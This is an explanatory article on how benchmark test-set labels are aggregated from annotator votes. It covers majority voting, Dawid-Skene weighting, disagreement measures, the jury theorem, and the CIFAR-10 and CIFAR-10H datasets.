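# Majority-vote labels and human disagreement in benchmark test sets

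## How test-set labels are made and scored against

A benchmark is a shared set of problems with recorded answers that researchers use to compare machine-learning models. In a classification benchmark, each problem, or item, is something like a photograph or a pair of sentences, and its answer is a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". People supply many of these labels, and benchmark makers often ask several annotators to label the same item. The annotators do not always agree, but the makers usually publish only one label per item. Scores in papers and on leaderboards measure how often a model matches the published label, so when annotators disagree, the score depends partly on how the makers combined their answers.

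Published labels are usually called "ground truth". In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) define this as the "assumed correct" labels that researchers use to train and evaluate models. They object that this view dismisses human disagreement as technical noise when it can be a real social signal. Some disagreement surely is noise, since annotators get tired and click the wrong button, but some comes from items that allow two readings, and the published label doesn't show which kind occurred.

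### Accuracy

Researchers split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A model can memorise its training items, so doing well on them shows little about how it handles new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, set out the formal version. They suppose that labelled items come from some underlying distribution, and what they want to know is the model's error rate over all of it. Nobody can observe the whole distribution, so researchers count errors on the *n* items of the test set instead. Accuracy is one minus that error rate, or equivalently:

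$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its published label and $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer. The bracketed term equals 1 when the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Many classifiers compute a probability for every class, but the scorer keeps only the most probable one. Krizhevsky (2009) scored the first models on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 this way in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*. A correct answer therefore gets the same score however narrowly the model preferred it, and all wrong answers count the same, however close they were.

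An accuracy figure also carries sampling error, because a different sample of test items would have given a slightly different score. Recht and colleagues calculate that a score of 90% on 2,000 items has a 95% confidence interval from 88.6% to 91.3%. That interval accounts for chance in which items were sampled, but it treats their labels as fixed. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker observe that standard evaluation does not usually treat labels as a source of uncertainty. It assumes that a second round of labelling would produce the same labels.

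### Collecting votes

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) is the fullest survey of how text datasets are labelled, covering 591 papers that introduced such datasets. The annotators may be volunteers, crowdworkers, contractors or subject experts. Written guidelines define when each label applies, and careful projects test them on a small batch first. Several annotators then label the same item, and each annotator's label is a vote.

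Project managers can catch careless work by inserting control items whose answers they already know, or by comparing each annotator with the majority and retraining or dropping those who disagree with it too often. Comparison with the majority cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with a defensible minority reading. Managers also compute agreement statistics. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Of the papers with human annotators, 52% reported an agreement statistic. Such statistics describe the dataset as a whole and do not show which items the annotators disputed.

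For that one needs the votes on each item. Suppose ten annotators look at one blurred photograph and vote as follows.

| Label | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0.4 |
| dog | 3 | 0.3 |
| deer | 2 | 0.2 |
| frog | 1 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column is the item's vote distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) express this in symbols in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. If $p_k$ of the $p$ annotators choose class $k$, the vote distribution gives class $k$ the value $p_k/p$, and the majority label is the class with the largest $p_k$. Here the majority label is "cat", although six of the ten annotators chose something else. Entropy and margin both summarise how spread out the distribution is.

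### From votes to a published label

Klie and colleagues use the term "adjudication" for turning several votes into one label. The simplest rule is to publish the label with the most votes. Researchers call this majority voting even when, as with the photograph, the winning label didn't get more than half the votes. It was the most common rule in the survey, reported by 34% of the papers to which adjudication applied.

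A stricter rule requires more than half of the votes. The photograph would need six votes for one label, but its most popular label has only four, so the makers would have to collect more votes or drop the item. Some projects require unanimity, or allow at most one dissenter. According to Stutz and colleagues, several editions of the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, in which systems judge whether one text follows from another, left out the examples on which annotators disagreed. Dropping these examples gives cleaner labels but removes the hard cases from the test, so a high score on the remaining items is weaker evidence of how a system would do on the ones removed.

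Majority voting needs a separate rule for ties. If one of the "deer" voters had said "dog", the photograph would have had four votes each for "cat" and "dog". Dataset creators commonly add one more annotator, often an expert, whose vote decides the published label. In the survey, 8% of papers described breaking ties by consulting additional workers or experts.

In expert adjudication, a skilled person inspects each item and decides its label. Klie and colleagues found this method in 14% of papers. It is slow and expensive. To save time, some projects send the expert only the items on which the first annotators disagreed. An expert can correct an error that most annotators shared, which no counting rule can do. If an item has two valid readings, the published label reflects only the expert's.

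These rules can give different labels for the same votes, and benchmarks use different ones. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, takes the majority of five votes. COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, marks a category of object as present if any one of eight annotators saw it. Readers often cannot tell which rule produced a label, because 46% of the papers in the survey reported their method unclearly or not at all. The survey covers text datasets released by late 2022 and leans towards well-known ones from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues think their figures make general practice look better than it is.

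### Weighting annotators by reliability

Counting rules give every annotator's vote equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for patient records, where several doctors had taken a history from the same patient and the true answers were unknown. Their method uses only the records to estimate how reliable each doctor is, and weights the doctors' answers accordingly.

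The model gives every annotator a table of probabilities, often called a confusion matrix: for each true class, how likely this annotator is to give each possible label. It also has a prevalence for each class, meaning how common that class is. With these numbers in hand, Bayes's rule turns the votes on an item into a probability for each class:

$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

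In this formula, $\pi_k$ is the prevalence of class $k$, $y_j$ is the vote of annotator $j$, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ casts that vote when $k$ is the true class. One multiplies the terms for each class, then rescales the results to sum to one.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the majority loses. There are two classes, with prevalences of 0.2 and 0.8. Two annotators vote for class 1 and a third votes for class 2. The first annotator says "1" with probability 0.75 when class 1 is true and 0.40 when class 2 is true; for the second, the figures are 0.65 and 0.30. The third is more dependable, and says "2" with probability 0.8 when class 2 is true but only 0.1 when class 1 is true. The products are

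- class 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- class 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After rescaling, class 1 has a probability of 0.11 and class 2 has 0.89. The prevalences account for part of this difference, but class 2 would still have come out ahead with equal prevalences, at about 0.66. The third annotator's single vote for class 2 favours it by a factor of 8, while the two votes for class 1 together favour that class by a factor of about 4.

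Nobody knows the annotators' tables in advance, so the method has to estimate tables and labels together. It does so with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Start from a guess at each item's label, for instance the majority label, and count how often each annotator departs from it. These counts fill in the tables and the prevalences.
2. Use the tables and prevalences to compute new class probabilities for every item, put these in place of the first guess, and repeat until the numbers settle.

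Annotators who agree with the consensus on most items gain weight on the disputed ones. An annotator whose answers are unrelated to the items ends up with no influence, but one who consistently swaps two classes remains useful because the model learns to swap them back. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many annotators are consistently wrong, the model cannot tell correct labels from incorrect ones. One protection is to give the algorithm some trusted answers to start from. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video clips with sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used it to set each annotator's initial error rates.

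Another weakness is that the original model assigns an annotator the same error rates on every item of a given class, even though some items are harder to label than others. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) add a difficulty for each item, an idea from the theory of school and aptitude tests. Their models inferred labels more consistently than most alternatives across six datasets, but the best method depended on the dataset. Plain majority voting is often hard to beat, which may help explain why Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used Dawid and Skene's method.

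Like the voting rules, the method assumes that each item has exactly one true class. The 0.89 in the example is the estimated probability that class 2 is the true class, not the share of people who would choose it. Two of the three annotators chose class 1. The makers of a benchmark then publish only the most probable class as the item's label.

### How CIFAR-10 got its labels

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test set holds 10,000 of them, 1,000 per class, so each test image counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Krizhevsky's web page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the classes as completely mutually exclusive; pickup trucks count neither as automobiles nor as trucks. The binary version of the files stores each image as 3,072 bytes of pixels and one byte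 for the label.

The images in CIFAR-10 come from an older collection, Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University built it by typing tens of thousands of English nouns into web search engines, keeping up to about 3,000 results for each and shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels. Each image was labelled with the search term that had found it. Krizhevsky called these labels "extremely unreliable" in his 2009 report, and the work on CIFAR-10 consisted of removing the wrong ones.

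Krizhevsky paid students by the hour to check the labels, so they had no reason to rush. Each student received one class and rejected any images that did not belong. These images came from searches for the class name and for narrower terms, such as "frigate" or "ocean liner" for ships. An image could stay if the class name was a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?", if it looked like a photograph, and if it showed only one prominent object of the class. Students had written instructions to treat wrongly including an image as worse than wrongly excluding one, and to keep images with unusual viewpoints or cluttered backgrounds. According to the report, "We personally verified every label." After removing duplicates, Krizhevsky drew the test images at random.

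Stutz and colleagues call this procedure "similar to majority voting", with a crowd-sourced label that an author then verified and possibly corrected. The 2009 report, the first-hand account, supports the verification but not the crowd-sourcing, and it mentions no vote count. An image entered the dataset if a student accepted it and the later check did not remove it. The nearest voting equivalent is a yes-or-no question on which two people must both say yes. Recht and colleagues repeated the process in 2018 to build a new test set. One of them picked about 9,000 candidates, and another removed those that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. They acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective.

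CIFAR-10's published labels are therefore not strictly majority labels, and they differ from majority labels in two ways that affect any later comparison with human votes. The first is that students did not choose among ten classes. A student with a folder of supposed cats, for example, decided only whether each picture would pass as a cat. Krizhevsky evidently saw the risk of suggestion, since the students' instructions were to accept a partly hidden object only if they might have named it correctly "without priming". ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, also had annotators confirm proposed labels. Its makers did take majority votes, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* explains that an automatic search had proposed each label and that the annotators did not know the other classes.

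The other difference is the size of the image behind each label. The search engines had matched each term to a full-size image, while the students checked the shrunken copy. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) therefore treats the published labels as if they had been assigned before the images were shrunk. A label can then be correct for the original photograph even when the 32-by-32-pixel copy doesn't show enough detail to confirm it. The annotators of CIFAR-10H, a later project that collected about fifty votes on every test image, saw only the small version.

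## What is lost when votes become one label

Fifty votes can be split very differently and still give an image the same label. The table shows three hypothetical images, A, B and C, with two measures of how much the annotators agreed.

| Image | Votes | Majority label | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 cat | cat | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 30 cat, 20 dog | cat | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| C | 26 cat, 12 dog, 12 frog | cat | 0.28 | 1.48 |

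A benchmark that keeps one label per item labels all three "cat", and a model that answers "cat" gets one point for each. Nobody who downloads the benchmark can tell that every annotator recognised A as a cat, while 24 of the 50 thought C was not a cat.

### How strong the agreement was

The margin is the vote share of the top label minus the share of the runner-up. For B that is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and for C it is 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28. The margin ranges from 0 for a tie to 1 when everyone chose the same label.

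Entropy takes in the whole vote distribution. If $p_k$ is the share of votes for label $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Labels without votes add nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits for B and 0.52 × 0.943 + 2 × 0.24 × 2.059 = 1.48 bits for C. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, so B is almost as disputed as a two-way vote can be. With ten classes, the maximum is about 3.32 bits, when every class gets the same number of votes. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, which would make B's entropy 0.67.

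C is the more disputed image by entropy, because its votes spread over three labels, but B is more disputed by margin. If five of B's "cat" voters had said "dog", the vote would have been tied, whereas C would have needed seven such switches. Entropy also changes little near an even split. Moving from 30 votes against 20 to 25 against 25 raises it only from 0.97 bits to 1, while the margin drops from 0.2 to 0. Margin is therefore better for finding published labels that could easily have been different, and entropy for finding images that people interpret in several ways.

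### Which label came second, and which classes people confuse

Margin and entropy don't depend on which labels received the votes. An image with 30 votes for "cat" and 20 for "truck" would have the same values as B, but the split would be much stranger. The test set's makers might suspect that the image showed two objects or that something had gone wrong in the labelling.

The runner-up also matters for scoring. Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so a model scores zero on B whether it answers "dog" or "ship", even though twenty of the fifty annotators chose "dog" and none chose "ship".

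Across many items, the minority votes show which classes people confuse. Researchers can count every vote on the images whose majority label is "cat". For A, B and C together, the count is 106 votes for "cat", 32 for "dog" and 12 for "frog". Repeating this for every class gives a table of human confusions, which researchers can compare with a table of a model's errors to see whether the model confuses the same classes as people do. With only the published labels, they can still tabulate the model's errors, but they have no human table to compare them with.

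### Who dissented

Vote distributions would restore everything described so far, but they would not show who cast each vote. Suppose a fourth image, D, has the same distribution as B, with 30 votes for "cat" and 20 for "dog". If the same 20 people said "dog" for both images, that would suggest they draw the line between cats and dogs in a different place from everyone else, whereas mostly different people saying "dog" would look more like guessing at a blurred picture. The distributions alone can't show which of these happened.

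Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail in what dataset makers release. Most dataset makers release only a single label for each item. Some release the vote distribution, some release the individual votes under anonymous annotator identifiers, and a few add facts about the annotators such as age, gender and race. Only the last two levels let users trace dissent to particular annotators.

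Prabhakaran and his co-authors measured how well the majority label matched each annotator's labels in three text datasets whose makers had released individual votes. One was GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), 82 people labelled the set for 27 emotions plus "neutral", and three or five of them labelled each comment. For six of the emotions, Prabhakaran and his co-authors computed Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same comments.

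A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes a large difference when a label is rare. Suppose the majority marks 20 comments out of 1,000 as disgusted, and an annotator also marks 20, but only 5 comments are marked by both. The two agree on 970 comments, or 97%, mostly because both leave nearly everything unmarked. Two people who each marked 20 comments at random would agree on about 96.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.23. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, gives a real case from laboratory medicine in which raw agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555.

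For "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators whose votes produced the majority label had a kappa below 0.3 with that label. Agreement was much higher for "joy", where most annotators agreed with the majority at about the same rate.

Some of the 27 may have been careless or misunderstood the task, as Prabhakaran and colleagues accept. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, but rarity does not fully explain the disagreement in this dataset. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, found that annotators generally agreed more on common emotions, but agreed fairly well on "fear", which is infrequent, and fairly poorly on "annoyance", which is frequent. On the other hand, the kappas probably overstate how well the majority label represents each annotator, because the annotator's own vote helped decide that label and counts for a lot among three voters.

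In a second dataset, where annotators judged whether texts were positive or negative, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators also agreed very little with the majority. Annotators in this dataset cast only about 40 votes each, compared with about 2,600 in the emotion dataset, so their individual kappas are rough estimates. The dataset also includes annotators' race, gender and political affiliation, which allowed a comparison between groups. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

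The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26, and it was the only significant result of three tests. In their literature review, Munir and colleagues make a much stronger claim, calling majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination that usually favours a Western, White and male perspective. The sentiment data give that claim some support on race and none on gender. They better support the more general claim that a majority label can be a poor match for the views of a large minority of the people who voted on it.

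Individual votes have practical uses as well. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that groups annotators who tend to agree with one another, models each group's labels, and combines them into one answer only at the end. On subjective language tasks, this method did better than training on majority labels or modelling every annotator separately. Forming the groups requires knowing how each annotator voted, which can't be recovered from majority labels or vote distributions.

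### Why more votes do not help

Collecting more votes before taking the majority makes the label more dependable, but it makes it harder to learn how uncertain an item is. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) proved this in *How many labelers do you have?* for a simplified model of labelling with two classes.

In their model, annotators vote independently, and the probability $p$ that an annotator says "cat" depends on the image. It rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 for images that look nothing like a cat to near 1 for obvious cats. If $m$ annotators vote and $m$ is odd, the majority label is "cat" with probability

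$$P(\text{majority} = \text{cat}) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $k$ votes for "cat", and the sum covers every $k$ for which "cat" wins. The table shows the result for an ambiguous image and a fairly clear one.

| Votes per image | Doubtful image, $p = 0.6$ | Clear image, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
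| 11 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With one vote per image, about 600 of a thousand doubtful images and 900 of a thousand clear ones get the label "cat", and a model trained on these labels can learn that the doubtful images are less certain. With 101 votes per image, about 980 of the doubtful images and 1,000 of the clear ones get that label, so the difference nearly disappears. The training labels look cleaner, but the model can no longer learn from them how often people disagree.

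A model trained on majority labels estimates how often a majority would say "cat", but the useful quantity is how often a person would. Cheng and colleagues calculated the size of this error for logistic regression, a standard classifier that computes log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the label "cat". With enough images, training on every individual vote gives the right log-odds, but training on majority labels exaggerates them by a factor that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of votes per image. Quadrupling the votes per image therefore roughly doubles that factor.

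Reducing the model's confidence afterwards to compensate would require knowing how many votes lay behind each label and how the annotators' votes depended on the image. Cheng and colleagues prove that the true level of uncertainty cannot be recovered without this knowledge, because different crowds can produce the same majority labels. In the table's example, images of some kind get the label "cat" 93% of the time. This could come from 51 annotators who each said "cat" with probability 0.6, or from a single annotator who said it with probability 0.93. Many of the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed did not even make clear how the votes were combined.

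A majority label carries information about the level of uncertainty only if the vote could plausibly have gone the other way. With $m$ votes, this requires $p$, the share of people who would choose a given label, to be within roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of one half. Outside that band, the label is nearly certain to be the same whether 70% or 99% of people would say "cat". As $m$ grows, the band narrows and fewer items fall inside it. Cheng and colleagues show that, in the typical case, the information majority labels hold about the overall level of uncertainty shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

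Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. When each label comes from many votes, no training method can reliably calibrate a model from majority labels alone. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) instead measures calibration against labels drawn from the vote distribution.

The proofs assume that all annotators respond to the same features of an image and that their votes are independent given the image. Neither assumption is quite true of real people, so Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on real votes. One dataset had 108 photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two similar blue birds, with 39 votes on each photograph. They trained one classifier on every vote and another on majority labels, using between 1 and 35 annotators, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both classifiers made fewer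 errors as the number of annotators grew. The classifier trained on every vote was more accurate, and its probabilities were closer to the annotators' vote shares.

On the full CIFAR-10H set, the two ways of training gave similar results, because most of the images are easy and the votes on an easy image like A contain little more than the majority label, "cat". On 441 harder images, where at most 90% of annotators agreed, training on every vote again did better. The loss from aggregation is therefore concentrated in the disputed images.

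### The case for majority labels

The formula that shows how majority labels lose uncertainty also provides the strongest argument for using them. If $p$ is instead the probability that an annotator gives the correct answer, the table's middle column shows that when each annotator is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 annotators and 98% of the time with 101.

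The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, in a 1785 work on majority decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement, in which a group chooses between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, then the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

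The majority's accuracy rises as voters are added if each voter's probability of being right, $p$, is above one half. Two voters added to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the existing vote was decided by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the losing side. They are $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to turn a wrong majority into a right one as to do the reverse. At $p = 0.6$, that ratio is 1.5. If $p$ is below one half, the ratio is below 1, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

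Majority voting substantially benefits a benchmark because it corrects occasional mistakes. An annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button, and on most images a few others will outvote the error. If the animal in B really was a cat, the 20 votes for "dog" were mistakes, and a model should be scored against "cat". Small panels still make errors, but under Condorcet's conditions those errors become rarer with each pair of annotators added.

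Annotators' votes may not be independent even if they can't see one another's votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, shared evidence and shared ways of thinking also make people right or wrong together. Annotators of one image see the same pixels and read the same instructions. If shrinking the photograph has made a cat look like a dog, most of them will say "dog", and fifty more votes will only make the wrong label look more reliable.

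One can allow for this by assuming that votes are independent once the shared evidence is fixed. But then the other condition fails, because some evidence makes most people more likely to be wrong than right. A later version of the theorem therefore requires only that helpful evidence be more common than misleading evidence, in a precise sense. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 1, which equals the probability that the evidence is helpful plus half the probability that it is neither helpful nor misleading. For example, if each image in a benchmark had two possible labels, and 3% of the images misled people while the rest helped them, majority labels would be right at most 97% of the time, however many votes the makers collected.

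Equal competence also matters, because adding annotators who are much less reliable than the existing ones can make the majority label less accurate. Methods such as Dawid and Skene's address this by weighting annotators by estimated reliability, but they don't address the problem of annotators relying on the same evidence.

The theorem also assumes that there is one correct answer, regardless of how people vote. This is usually reasonable for a photograph of an animal, since the animal belongs to some species. It is less clear that there is one correct answer to whether a Reddit comment expresses disgust. If two careful readers can disagree about that and both be right, the theorem doesn't apply. The argument for aggregating votes is therefore much stronger for CIFAR-10 than for GoEmotions.

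Cheng and colleagues add an argument for majority labels that does not depend on each item's label being right. Training on every vote requires a model of how annotators behave. Theirs is a curve that relates what an image looks like to the probability of each vote, and their results on speed of learning depend on whether that curve is correct. The table shows how the variance (random error) in the learned boundary between the two classes changes as the number of votes per image, $m$, grows.

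| Model of the annotators | Training on every vote | Training on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | falls as $1/m$ | falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Wrong | stops falling | falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |

If the model is correct, collecting sixteen times as many votes cuts the variance to a sixteenth when training on all the votes, but only to a quarter when training on majority labels. If the model is wrong, extra votes eventually stop helping the method that uses all of them, because the mismatch between the assumed curve and the real one does not average out. With majority labels, the variance keeps falling because the majority label depends mainly on which label annotators are more likely to choose, and much less on the exact shape of the curve.

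Real annotators surely don't follow any textbook curve, so this is a serious point in favour of majority labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it may justify heavy data cleaning when the labelling process is hard to model. But the advantage concerns where the boundary between classes lies, and the exaggerated confidence still grows with $\sqrt{m}$ when the model of the annotators is wrong.

Estimating the annotators' behaviour from the data and then training on all the votes can keep much of both benefits. Cheng and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, this restores the faster $1/m$ rate. They also tried related methods on CIFAR-10 images with simulated annotators. Labels from Dawid and Skene's method gave lower test error than majority labels, and using that method's probabilities instead of its single best label lowered the error further. Training directly on all the votes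 gave the lowest error, but the simulation favoured this approach because the researchers generated the votes from the same kind of model that they then fitted.

All these methods need the individual votes, which users cannot recover from majority labels. Users who have the votes can still compute the majority themselves. For some benchmarks, the votes are already lost. According to Cheng and colleagues, the creators of ImageNet no longer have the intermediate label information from its construction.

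## CIFAR-10H: about fifty human votes for every CIFAR-10 test image

CIFAR-10 has no earlier votes to recover, so Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected new ones for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid people online to sort all 10,000 test images into the ten classes, and released the votes, about fifty per image, as CIFAR-10H.

They chose CIFAR-10 partly because researchers were still testing leading classifiers on it and because its test set was small enough to label many times. Its tiny images were also useful for measuring disagreement. People seldom misjudge a large, clear photograph of a truck or a frog, so a few dozen votes on each would have shown very little disagreement.

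### Design

The annotators were 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After a practice phase, each worker labelled 200 images, 20 from each class. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) used the same votes to test psychological theories of categorisation and describes the display in more detail. Workers saw each image enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 160 by 160, with the ten labels in a ring around it. The enlargement smoothed the blocks of colour but added no detail. The order of the labels varied between workers, so a tendency to click in one part of the ring would not favour any class.

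Peterson and colleagues asked workers to click a label "as quickly and accurately as possible" but set no time limit. Every 20 trials, they showed an obvious image to check whether the worker was paying attention. They discarded the votes of anyone who scored below 75% on these checks, which meant missing three or more of about ten. Only 14 people failed. The remaining 2,557 workers cast 200 votes each, making up the dataset's total of 511,400.

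The average image received 51 votes. Peterson and colleagues report a range of 47 to 63, while Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report 50 to 63 in *Human-in-the-Loop*. Workers earned $1.50 for a session that took 15 minutes on average, or about $6 an hour. They spent at most 4.5 seconds per image on average, since the 15 minutes also covered practice and checks.

### The released files

According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the files contain the published label and the vote distribution for each test image, along with every individual vote and its trial number, reaction time and anonymous worker identifier. Users can trace all of one worker's votes, but the files don't include the worker's age, gender or other personal details.

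The extra fields help with questions that vote distributions alone can't answer. A vote for "truck" on a clear picture of a frog looks more like a slip if the worker clicked unusually fast. A worker who often disagrees with everyone else may be careless or may have received harder images.

*CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) describes a method that uses annotator identities to separate these last two cases. An annotator's score depends partly on how often they agree with the consensus and partly on the average probability of the labels they chose, estimated by combining a trained classifier with all the votes on each image. If two annotators disagree with the consensus equally often, the method gives a higher score to the one whose disagreements fall on disputed images and on labels to which the classifier also assigns a relatively high probability.

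### How far the annotators agreed

Published summaries of CIFAR-10H seem to contradict one another, mostly because their figures count different things. One paper reports that 36% of the images are unanimous and another reports more than 80%, while a third describes around 30% as having high disagreement.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report the lowest figure for unanimity, a direct count of 3,565 images (35.7%) on which every worker chose the same label. The other 6,435 had at least one dissenting vote, but usually not many. They measured entropy on a scale from 0, for unanimity, to 1, for an even split across all ten classes, and found a mean of 0.075, or about 0.25 bits. An image has roughly that entropy when 48 of 50 people choose one label and the other two both choose another. Most of the images with any disagreement fell well below the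 mean.

The share of unanimous images shows very little about how many images are ambiguous, because a single misclick among some fifty votes breaks unanimity. If no image were ambiguous and every worker independently clicked the wrong label 2% of the time, the chance that all 51 votes on an image agreed would be 0.98 to the power of 51, or 36%, almost exactly the observed share. But errors at that rate would almost never produce an image with ten dissenting votes, and CIFAR-10H has many such images.

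The higher figure comes from Cheng and colleagues, who write that more than 80% of the images have a unanimous label. This cannot be literally true, because Hechinger and colleagues counted 3,406 different patterns of votes in the dataset. If 8,000 images were unanimous, they would produce at most one pattern for each combination of class and number of votes, which is fewer than 200. The other 2,000 images could add at most 2,000 more, for a total below 2,200.

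This is probably because Cheng and colleagues had just turned the ten-way choice into ten yes-or-no questions, such as "cat or not?". An image with 30 votes for "cat" and 20 for "dog" is contested on two of these questions and unanimous on the other eight. If they counted by question, more than 80% of the results would be unanimous as long as the contested images had votes for about three labels or fewer on average. The 441 harder images in their training test come from the same yes-or-no version. They are images where between 10% and 90% of the votes went to a chosen class, so 441 may not be the total number of images with 90% agreement or less.

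The 30% figure comes from Peterson and colleagues, who remarked that the bulk of human uncertainty lies in approximately 30% of the images. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, restate this as around 30% of images having "high inter-annotator disagreements" and credit it to Battleday and colleagues. Peterson and colleagues were describing how concentrated the disagreement is, and they set no threshold for "high". Since most of the 6,435 contested images had less than the mean entropy, an image at the edge of the top 30% probably had only about two dissenters.

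Collins and colleagues found 886 images, about 9% of the test set, with an entropy of at least 0.25. They apparently used the same scale from 0 to 1, on which a vote of 37 to 13 scores almost exactly 0.25. Their 9% is a better guide to how many images divide people substantially than 30% or 64%.

They also report that about 77% of the images had votes on "only two labels". That figure must include the unanimous images, because only 64% received votes for more than one label. The other 23% or so therefore received votes for three or more labels, though the third label may have had only one vote.

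Disagreement was more common between classes that look alike. Battleday and colleagues found that people most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. Singh and Pakrashi found that the deer and cat classes had the highest average entropy. Hechinger and colleagues show one picture with the published label "deer" that received votes for almost every class.

Class sizes change little when test images are counted by majority label. Hechinger and colleagues found between 981 and 1,015 images per class, compared with 1,000 by published label. So at least 19 images have a majority label that differs from the published one. The true number may be larger, because an image that changes from cat to dog cancels out one that changes from dog to cat in these counts. Battleday and colleagues judged single human votes to be about as accurate on these images as the best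 classifiers of 2020.

### Training on the votes

Peterson and colleagues collected the votes mainly to train image classifiers. A network in training adjusts itself to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which for one image is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ and $p_k$ is the target. If the target is a published label, $p_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for all others, and the network does best by putting all its probability on one answer. If the target is a soft label, an image with 30 votes for "cat" and 20 for "dog" has targets of 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match them.

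Their first experiment compared the two kinds of target on eight convolutional networks, the dominant type of image classifier in the 2010s. Because the votes covered only the test set, Peterson and colleagues trained on 9,000 of the test images at a time and measured accuracy on the 50,000 images of the original training set. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% with published labels to 84.5% with soft labels.

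They expected soft labels to help more on images that were less like the training data. Their most distant test set used ImageNet photographs of things only loosely related to the ten classes, such as gazelles and ibexes for "deer" and zebras for "horse". Soft labels raised average accuracy on this set from 49.4% to 51.4%. They also improved the accuracy of every network on every test set.

Cross-entropy improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant set. It heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

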